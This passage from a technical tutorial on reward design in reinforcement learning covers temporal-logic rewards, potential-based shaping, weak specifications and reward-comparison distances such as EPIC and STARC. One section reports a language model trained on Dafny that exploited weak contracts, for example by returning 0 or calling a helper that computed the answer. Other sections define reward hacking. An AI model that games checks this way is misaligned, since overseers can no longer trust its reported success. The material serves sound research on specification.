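For some other specifications, this reward requires knowing which regions the policy will never leave. A second design needs only the specification. It rewards states in B, penalizes states in A but not in B, and discounts only the steps with a nonzero reward.

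Both designs were tested on a slippery 20 × 20 grid with eight specifications. For each specification, the tests used one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that didn't. The certificates were valid for all eight successful policies and for none of the others, whose probabilities of success ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 according to PRISM.

Anyone can check the two properties directly, so a certificate's validity doesn't depend on how W was found. A neural network's estimate of the value function could serve as a certificate, but Abate and coauthors computed the values exactly and left neural networks for later work. Their certificates prove only satisfaction with probability 1, so they can't help in environments such as Gross's Frozen Lake, where even the best policy sometimes fails.

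### Making the reward easier to learn from

A machine that gives reward only for success may leave an agent with no reward for thousands of steps. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) reduces this problem by letting formulas have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, and "x and y" has the smaller of the two values. "Eventually x" has the highest value that x reaches during the episode, and "always x" has the lowest. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and decreases to 0 as the pole tilts to 0.209 radians.

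A reward monitor tracks these values and, at every step, gives the agent a reward equal to the formula's degree of truth. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor blocks all its rewards for the rest of the episode. Adalat and Belardinelli compared these monitors with true-or-false monitors and with hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. The new monitors led to higher average task completion than true-or-false monitors in 11 environments, but beat the hand-written reward in only three. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, completion was 95% with the new monitor, 5% with the true-or-false one and 99% with the hand-written reward.

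The monitor provably computes the formula's degree of truth correctly at each step, but an agent maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards. Suppose a robot can settle in a nearby spot where "eventually at the target" has the value 0.6, or walk for five steps without reward to a spot where it has the value 1. With γ = 0.9, the nearby spot returns 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and the farther one returns 0.9⁵/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 5.9, so the optimal policy is to settle in the nearby spot. A designer who uses graded rewards should still check their optimal policies.

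Another approach is to change the specification. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which works on tasks made of steps such as "reach this region while avoiding that one". When an agent succeeds too rarely at a step, AutoSpec tries four changes in order:

1. Shrink the target region or the region where the agent may travel, using places where it succeeded or failed.
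2. Add a waypoint halfway along successful trajectories.
3. Restrict the starting region to places from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. Add a route through another region that already appears in the specification.

AutoSpec keeps the first change to the specification that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold. Ambadkar and coauthors prove that every trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. In a nine-room maze, a target region included a blocked room that the agent could not leave. Removing that room from the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated mazes of 100 rooms, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. With a learning algorithm that spread its exploration too thinly, the agent never completed some steps, so AutoSpec had no successful trajectories to learn from and could not help.

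AutoSpec searches for changes to a specification that make the task easier to learn, but it doesn't check for unwanted behavior that the original allows. An agent can therefore satisfy both the original and the revised specification without doing what the designer intended.

### When the specification is too weak

A correct translation carries every mistake in the specification over to the reward. For example, every policy of the cleaning robot satisfies the faulty formula ¬dump, so a reward correctly derived from this formula makes every policy optimal, including the endless loop.

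A trajectory can also satisfy a formula vacuously, by avoiding the situation the formula describes. Suppose the robot can stand idle, and the designer writes □(clean → ○stop), "the robot stops right after any cleaning". A robot that never cleans satisfies this formula. The lowest and highest probabilities on the full model would not reveal the problem, because they are 0 and 1, as they should be. The designer can instead compute the highest probability that the formula holds and the robot never cleans. This probability is 1, so the specification also has to require cleaning.

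In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found that language models exploit such weaknesses. Tan trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each problem included a contract stating what the program had to guarantee. The model earned full reward if the verifier proved that its program met the contract, and a small reward if the program only compiled. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

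Tan then read the model's solutions to five of these problems and found that some of the success came from weak contracts. The contract for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least 0. The model returned 0, which met the contract without solving the problem. The contract for another problem, about the area of a farm, included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. This program gives correct results, but the model did not have to work out the solution, which was the skill Tan wanted to train. Because Tan read only five problems' solutions, it is unclear how much of the overall improvement came from these shortcuts.

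To remove such problems, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of Dafny problems on difficulty, how well the contract matched the written task, and how much of the solution it revealed. Of the 2,334 problems, 1,149 passed. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new run also used a different output format and problems from more sources, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

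A verifier can't detect a weak contract, because it checks only whether the program meets the contract. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that any program meets the contract "ensures true". A less obvious example is a contract for finding the largest number in a list, if it requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, that contract would accept 100.

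They measure the strength of a contract by running a correct program on some inputs, changing its outputs to wrong ones, and counting how many of the wrong answers the contract rejects. They give four wrong answers for the largest-number program:

| Input | Wrong output | Contract: at least as large as every element | Same contract, and the result must be in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
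| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

Both contracts cover only nonempty lists, so neither rejects the last answer, even though the program should return −1 for an empty list. Huang and coauthors trained models to write contracts. The reward included the share of wrong answers that a contract rejected. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% higher on this measure, in relative terms, than one trained only to imitate examples, and the verifier accepted its output 50% more often, also in relative terms.

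A designer can test a specification for an agent in the same way. For the robot that can stand idle, one good trajectory is "clean, stop". Altered versions include "clean, dump, clean, stop", "clean, dump, idle forever" and "idle forever". The formula □(clean → ○stop) rejects the first two but accepts the third, while the earlier formula φ, which requires exactly one cleaning and no dumping, rejects all three. Huang's team takes the program's outputs as correct, so their measure can't detect when a contract faithfully describes a faulty program. A new task may have no existing program, in which case the designer has to supply the good trajectories.

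## Adding guidance without changing the optimal policy

Rewards given only for success are hard to learn from, so designers often shape them by adding smaller rewards for progress. These added rewards can change the optimal policy, as in Knox's example of an agent rewarded for each step toward a goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

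The cleaning robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer starts from the earlier reward of 1 for stopping in a clean room, with γ = 0.9. The robot earns nothing until it stops, so the designer adds a bonus b for each cleaning. In a clean room, stopping is worth 1, while dumping rubbish, cleaning again and then stopping is worth 0.9b + 0.81, so dumping is better whenever b is above about 0.21. With b = 0.9 and a dirty room at the start, cleaning and dumping forever returns 4.74, while the intended policy of cleaning once and stopping returns 1.8.

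### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that never causes this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives a number for each state, usually higher for states closer to success. The bonus for each step is then

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward F adds the discounted potential Φ of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. For any transition probabilities, base reward R and bounded Φ, a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R.

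For the cleaning robot, let Φ be 1 for a clean room and 0 for the dirty room and the final state.

| Action | True reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dump rubbish | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Stop | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The robot now receives a reward as soon as it cleans. The intended policy returns 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9. In the loop, the robot gains 0.9 by cleaning and loses 0.9 × 1 by dumping on the next step, so the loop returns 0. Both returns are the same as before shaping.

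The proof adds up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory of N steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. As N grows, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero, because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent has no influence over its starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount:

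J_{R+F}(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

As Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. The tolerance ε stays the same because shaping doesn't change the differences in value between policies. A reward that meets any of the three pass criteria before shaping still meets it afterwards. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already described transformations in 1975 that preserve the optimal policy.

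A good potential is an estimate of the optimal value function V∗. In one of their grid worlds, Ng and his coauthors gave the agent a reward of −1 per step, and about 80% of its moves went in the intended direction. They therefore used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. If the designer could set Φ exactly equal to V∗, the agent would only need to look one step ahead, but a designer who knows V∗ has already solved the task. For the cleaning robot, V∗ is 0.9 in the dirty room and 1 in the clean room. With these values as the potential, the total reward is 0 for cleaning or stopping and −0.19 for dumping.

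### What the necessity half claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding any bonus without the potential-based form changes the optimal policy for some combination of transition probabilities and base reward. Such a bonus may not cause harm in the designer's own environment.

For example, a bonus of 0.1 for each cleaning is not potential-based, but it leaves the cleaning robot's optimum unchanged because it is below 0.21. Now suppose the robot's off switch works on only one attempt in 20, and a failed attempt leaves the robot in the clean room. Trying to stop is then worth about 0.34, while dumping and cleaning forever is worth 0.47, so the same bonus makes the loop optimal even though the true reward still comes only from stopping.

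The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know more. Someone training a robot on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump across the grid. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that the converse often holds even with such knowledge. If different actions might lead to any two possible next states of a state, potential-based bonuses are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies for every base reward and every environment the designer considers possible.

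### Testing whether a bonus is potential-based

Jenner and colleagues also prove that a bonus is potential-based, with a bounded potential, if and only if all infinite trajectories from the same state collect the same discounted total of bonuses. In a small model, this gives a complete test:

1. Treat the final state as repeating forever with no bonus.
2. From each state, follow any one possible trajectory forever, add up its discounted bonuses, and set Φ(s) to minus the total.
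3. Check that F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every possible transition.

For example, the simple bonus of 0.9 for each cleaning fails the test. A robot that stops in the clean room collects no bonus, so Φ(clean) = 0. From the dirty room it collects 0.9 by cleaning and then stopping, so Φ(dirty) = −0.9. The bonus for dumping would then have to be 0.9 × (−0.9) − 0 = −0.81, but it is 0.

If a bonus passes the test, it preserves the optimal policies whatever the base reward. A bonus that fails may still preserve them, as the harmless bonus of 0.1 does, so the designer then has to solve the model with and without the bonus and compare the optimal policies.

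In a larger environment, the designer can compare pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end states. If their total discounted bonuses differ, the bonus isn't potential-based. Agreement on every pair proves the bonus is potential-based only if any two steps out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later.

### Terminal states, time limits and discounting

The cancellation depends on the last discounted potential shrinking to zero. If an episode ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish.

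Suppose an agent in a state with potential 0 can end the episode through exit A, for a reward of 1, or exit B, for a reward of 0.8. The designer gives A a potential of 0 and B a potential of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, shaping leaves A's reward at 1 but raises B's to 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the agent chooses the wrong exit. If B were an ordinary state where the agent stayed forever, shaping would subtract 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 from the reward at each later step. Discounted to the moment of choice, these penalties would total 0.45 and exactly cancel B's shaping bonus, but they never occur because the episode ends at B.

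Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more extreme example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward for any discount factor above about 0.1. His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory ends. He had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the potential of the second-to-last state remains in the return.

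The same rule applies to time limits. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer sets Φ = 2 for a clean room and ends each episode after three steps. The sequence "clean, dump, clean" then earns 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1.8 ≈ 1.46, more than the 0.9 from "clean, stop". If the program sets the potential to zero when time runs out, the last cleaning earns no bonus and the total is 0. Grześ notes that a state needs zero potential only in trajectories that end there and can keep its usual potential in others.

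Even adding the same constant to every reward can change the optimal policy in a task that can end. In a task that never ends, adding a constant k is the same as shaping with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state, so the optimal policy stays the same. The cleaning robot's task can end, and its final state must have zero potential, so adding a constant is not equivalent to shaping there. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the intended policy has a return of 2.8 and the endless loop has a return of 10.

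The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the agent. A programmer might leave out γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus. With Φ = 10 for a clean room, the reward is then 10 for cleaning, −10 for dumping and −9 for stopping. An agent with γ = 0.9 gets 1.9 from the intended policy and 5.26 from the loop.

### Potentials that depend on actions or change during training

A designer may want to recommend an action, not just a state. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the bonus to γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The same cancellation lowers the value of each action by Φ(s, a), which may differ between actions in the same state, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's value before it chooses.

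For example, suppose the designer sets Φ to 0.5 for stopping in a clean room and 0 for everything else. If the robot will act optimally afterwards, the shaped value of stopping is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the shaped value of dumping is 0.81. A robot that chose the action with the higher shaped value would dump rubbish, even though the designer meant to encourage stopping. Adding the potentials back gives the correct values, 1 and 0.81.

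A potential can also change during training, for instance as the designer learns which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if the bonus is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where each potential is the one in use when the agent is in that state. The value that the agent gains on entering a state must be the value that it loses on leaving. Suppose instead that the robot gains 0.9 × 1 on entering the clean room, but a program uses an older potential of 0.5 when the robot leaves. Cleaning then pays 0.9, dumping −0.5 and stopping 0.5. The loop returns 2.37 and the intended policy 1.35.

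This mismatch can easily occur when an agent stores past steps and learns from them again later. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes two ways of updating the stored bonuses. If a program updates only the potential of the state the agent entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both potentials with the current Φ, the bonus has the correct form at that moment. But the agent then learns from a series of different rewards, and although they all have the same optimal policies, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its learning will converge.

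### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Advice can be hard to express as a potential. An expert may find it easier to reward particular actions directly, for example by giving a reward of 1 for every step to the right. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which learns a potential Φ(s, a) from such rewards during training. They claimed that if Φ starts at zero, the agent can simply choose the action with the highest shaped value and still end up with an optimal policy.

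Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. The shaping lowers the action values by the current potential, not the initial one, so starting at zero isn't enough. The method learns Φ as a value function for the negative of the expert's reward E. Once it has finished learning, Φ satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

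so the bonus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals E(s, a). The agent receives the expert's reward as an ordinary bonus, with no protection against bad advice.

The researchers tested this on a grid of four squares, with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the original method did not learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back before each choice fixed this, but good advice then slowed learning. The potential of a recommended action kept falling after the agent had received its bonus, so adding the current potential back discouraged the action.

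Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary action values Q(s, a) and, separately, an estimate A(s, a) of how much reward the expert would give in the future. It chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a), where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Once ξ is 0, the advice has no direct effect on the agent's choices. On a larger grid and a pole-balancing task, PIES with good advice learned faster than an agent without advice. It still found the optimal policy on the small grid when the advice was bad.

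Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, can change the optimal policy, as other advice can. An agent may watch a source of random noise, which never becomes familiar, instead of doing its task. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested PIES and two potential-based methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None did better than an unmodified exploration bonus.

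Forbes and colleagues developed a method that changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. If the cleaning robot gets a bonus of 0.9 for each cleaning, then dumping, cleaning and then stopping is worth 1.62 in a clean room, compared with 1 for stopping right away. The method would add a penalty of slightly more than 0.62 for dumping, which is just enough to make stopping better. It outperformed the unmodified bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The exact correction requires the true optimal values, but in practice the method estimates them with neural networks, so errors can weaken the guarantee that the best actions stay the same.

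### Other changes that preserve optimal policies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant also preserves the optimal policies in every environment. It multiplies the gaps between returns by that constant, so a designer who checks near-optimal policies has to multiply ε by it too.

A third kind of change applies when an action can lead to several next states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call it S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). It changes the rewards for the different next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. Suppose an attempt to deliver a parcel succeeds half the time and gets a reward of 1 only if it succeeds. Giving a reward of 0.5 for every attempt, successful or not, keeps the expected reward the same, so every policy has the same expected return.

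Redistribution is safe only if the transition probabilities stay the same. A reward of −52 for a successful delivery and 53 for a failure also averages 0.5 when the success rate is 50%. But if the success rate rises to 60%, the expected reward becomes −10, while the original reward would give 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's transition probabilities change, then for any chosen value, some redistribution that was harmless before makes the action's expected reward equal that value in the new environment.

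They also describe every possible change that preserves the optimal actions in a given environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as R₁ in every state if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The designer can choose any Ψ, give each optimal action exactly the expected reward that makes the two sides equal, and give every other action any smaller amount. With Ψ = 0, for example, the designer could pay the cleaning robot 0 for cleaning or stopping and −1 for dumping.

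Many of these changes alter the order of the non-optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if they differ by a combination of potential-based shaping, positive scaling and redistribution. Some measures of the distance between rewards therefore ignore these three changes.

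| Change to the reward | What it preserves | Where this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | The order of all policies | All environments |
| Potential-based shaping | The order of all policies | All environments, with the same discount factor and zero potential where episodes end |
| Redistribution over next states | The order of all policies | Environments with the same transition probabilities |
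| Any change that satisfies the condition on Ψ | The optimal policies | In general, only the environment and discount factor used to choose it |

Preserving only the optimal policies is risky if the environment may change, as in the earlier example where state A became unreachable.

### What shaping leaves unchanged

Potential-based shaping doesn't always help an agent learn, because a misleading potential can send it toward the wrong states for a long time. Bahrpeyma describes experiments with deep neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory this doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that stops training early may therefore behave differently with and without shaping, even though both rewards have the same optimum.

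Shaping also preserves any mistake in the base reward. Suppose the designer adds the potential of 1 for a clean room to the original faulty reward, which gives 1 for every cleaning and nothing for stopping. The reward is then 1.9 for cleaning and −1 for dumping or stopping. The intended policy still returns 1 and the endless loop still returns 5.26. A designer should therefore write the base reward and the shaping bonus separately, check the base reward's optimum by the methods in the earlier sections, and check that the bonus is potential-based.

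## Comparing a candidate reward with a trusted one

How similar two rewards look doesn't show whether they favor the same policies. Potential-based shaping changes a reward's values but not how it ranks policies, and two rewards that look alike can have opposite optima. This matters when a designer has a reward they trust but can't train on. For example, experts may be able to score a trajectory reliably, but far too slowly to score millions of them. The designer then trains on a candidate that is faster to compute, and needs to know how much true return they could lose by doing so. Researchers who develop reward-learning methods face the same question when they test a learned reward on a benchmark whose true reward is known.

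### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. In symbols, the set of policies under consideration contains π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. An unhackable candidate would be very safe to train on, because the true return cannot fall while the candidate's return rises, whatever path training takes and whenever it stops. Ties do not count as disagreement, so a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, is unhackable with any other reward but useless for training.

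In the cleaning task, a policy is a single number, the probability p of dumping rubbish in a clean room. With a penalty c for dumping and γ = 0.9, the expected return is

J(p) = (1 − 0.9cp)/(1 − 0.81p)

and its slope has the same sign as 0.9 − c for every p. Suppose the trusted reward has a penalty of 2, so its return falls as p rises.

| Candidate's penalty | Candidate's return as p rises | Ranking of policies | Pair |
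|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls | Same as the trusted reward | Unhackable |
| 0.9 | Stays the same | All tied | Unhackable, but trivial |
| 0.5 | Rises | Reversed | Hackable |

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on a policy set that contains an open set, they rank all its policies in exactly the same order. Even in a larger task, then, a designer cannot find a non-trivial candidate that ignores some distinctions on such a set but never reverses one. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of near-optimal policies for any tolerance ε above zero, so the result still applies when the designer considers only policies that score well.

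Like the method of Abel and colleagues for finding a reward, the proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in the discounted visit counts:

1. If a policy set contains an open set, its visit counts do too. From some point, they can therefore move a little in any direction that the environment allows.
2. Each non-trivial reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest.
3. If these directions differ between the two rewards, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable.
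4. If the directions are the same, the two returns rise and fall together everywhere, because both are linear. The rewards then rank all policies alike.

An example from the paper shows why random policies matter. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the trusted reward gives 1 for each. A candidate gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, this pair is unhackable, because any change that lowers the candidate's return removes at least 1 from both returns, and cleaning the kitchen can add only 1 back to the trusted one. The pair becomes hackable once the robot can act randomly. Cleaning only the attic, and doing so half the time, returns 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen returns 1 under the trusted reward and 0 under the candidate, so the two rewards rank these policies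 in opposite orders.

For finite policy sets, such as all deterministic policies, the paper has a more encouraging theorem that every trusted reward has a non-trivial candidate that is unhackable with it but ranks the policies differently. The proof finds one by gradually changing the trusted reward until two policies tie, just before they would swap places. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the visit counts must also not lie on a single line.

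The cleaning robot shows why this correction is necessary. It has two deterministic policies, and a non-trivial reward must prefer one of them. Two non-trivial rewards therefore either agree completely or disagree completely. The visit counts of the robot's random policies lie on the line through those of the two deterministic policies, so the table above has only three kinds of outcome.

Almost every imperfect candidate is hackable, so knowing that a particular one is hackable does little to help predict how it will behave. The definition counts tiny losses, as well as policy changes that training would never make. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. This would earn a low candidate return and a high true return, but training on dishes is very unlikely to produce it. Two rewards can also be hackable even if they have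 the same optimal policies. A designer therefore needs to know how large the loss could be.

If the candidate and trusted rewards never differ by more than δ on any step, a policy's returns under the two differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal for the candidate then has a trusted return at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below the optimum. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 2. But the step-by-step difference is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. Doubling a reward changes its values without changing the ranking, while a very small reward is close to its own negative, which reverses the ranking.

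### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It takes three steps:

1. Choose a distribution over states, a distribution over actions, and a "coverage distribution" over transitions (s, a, s′).
2. Convert each reward to a canonical form:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γ m_avg

Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are drawn independently from the distributions in step 1, and m_avg is the average of m(x) over states x drawn from the same state distribution.
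3. Draw transitions from the coverage distribution, compute the correlation r between the two canonical rewards, and take √((1 − r)/2) as the distance.

The canonical form removes shaping. Shaping by a potential Φ lowers the reward of every transition out of s by Φ(s), which lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting this average cancels the change. The term for s′ likewise cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′, and the last term removes constants. Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is 0 for two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling. The distance is at most 1.

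The EPIC distance D limits how much true return an agent can lose by following a policy π_B that is optimal for the candidate instead of a policy π_A that is optimal for the trusted reward R_A:

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the trusted reward. K must be large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution draws it. If an optimal policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution never draws, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply. A uniform distribution avoids this, but K can then be as large as |S|² × |A|.

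A small EPIC distance is not enough to pass a candidate, because the bound can be weak, as the cleaning robot shows. Suppose that every state has two actions, which differ only in the clean room, that rewards depend only on the state and action, and that all the distributions are uniform. The EPIC distance is then about 0.04 between penalties of 0.8 and 1, which rank all policies in opposite orders, but about 0.12 between penalties of 1 and 2, which rank them identically. If the trusted penalty is 1 and the candidate's is 0.8, the candidate's optimal policy is the endless loop, which loses 0.47 of true return. No policy can lose more than that, yet the bound, with K = 18, is above 80.

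EPIC did better in the experiments by Gleave's team. In one small grid, two rewards had the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeded, so watching trained agents would not have distinguished them. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27. Their optimal policies do differ if the agent can slip, because one reward penalizes falling off a cliff much more. In a task where an agent moves along a line, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between rewards that differed only by shaping. A simpler method that correlates the returns of whole episodes gave 0.56, because shaping changes the return by an amount that depends on the random starting state.

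The team also compared rewards for moving around a wall to a goal. They measured the distances between rewards using three coverage distributions, drawn from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the agents' true return.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
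|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

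The distance separated good from bad among the four learned rewards with every coverage distribution tested. Without it, the two rewards learned from demonstrations would have been easy to misjudge. The method that produced them trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed.

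The Mirage reward was designed to defeat the method. It equals the trusted reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The random policy rarely reaches this spot and the expert's task doesn't require going there, so with either policy's distribution the measured distance between the two rewards was close to zero. The mixture revealed the fault because its trajectories often went around the wall and then strayed from the goal. A designer who doesn't know where an exploit might be can't be sure that a particular mixture will visit it.

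### STARC

EPIC's canonical form also needs rewards for transitions that never happen in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions, since its training data included none. The paper's distance, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities to reduce this problem, but comes with no bound on regret.

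Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that EPIC distances can mislead in every environment, not only the cleaning robot's. In each environment, some pairs of rewards have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to zero even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other. This does not contradict EPIC's regret bound, because ‖R_A‖₂ can be very large even when the best and worst policies have almost equal returns. Other pairs rank all policies alike in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance. For example, suppose two rewards are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves, and the second gives the reverse. Under both rewards, that action has a positive expected reward and nothing else does, so they rank all policies alike.

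STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that fixes both problems. It removes redistribution over next states as well as shaping, using the environment's actual transition probabilities:

1. Fix any policy π and compute its value function Vπ under each reward.
2. Replace each reward by c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γVπ(S′)] − Vπ(s), where S′ is the next state.
3. Divide the result by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
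4. Measure the distance between the two results.

For the cleaning robot, let π be the policy that cleans once and stops. Vπ is 1 in the dirty room and 0 in the clean room. The new reward is 0 for cleaning and stopping, and 0.9 − c for dumping. After the new reward is divided by its size, the reward for dumping is the same negative number for every c above 0.9, and the same positive number for every c below 0.9. Rewards with penalties of 1 and 2 therefore have a distance of 0, while those with penalties of 0.8 and 1 are as far apart as possible.

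Let d be the STARC distance between the trusted reward R₁ and the candidate R₂. If the candidate ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U d (max J₁ − min J₁)

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies. This covers any change during training that does not lower the candidate's return, not just the final optimum. There is also a matching lower bound. Some pair of policies that meets the same condition loses at least L d (max J₁ − min J₁). The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance with both bounds equals STARC up to constant factors.

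A designer still has to work out U to guarantee that the loss stays below a particular amount. Without U, the distance is mainly useful for choosing between candidates. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains how to interpret a version scaled from 0 to 1, where a distance near 0 means that two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so a candidate at 0.5 is no better than an unrelated reward.

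Skalse and colleagues measured how well different distances between rewards correlated with the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring size and distance with sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

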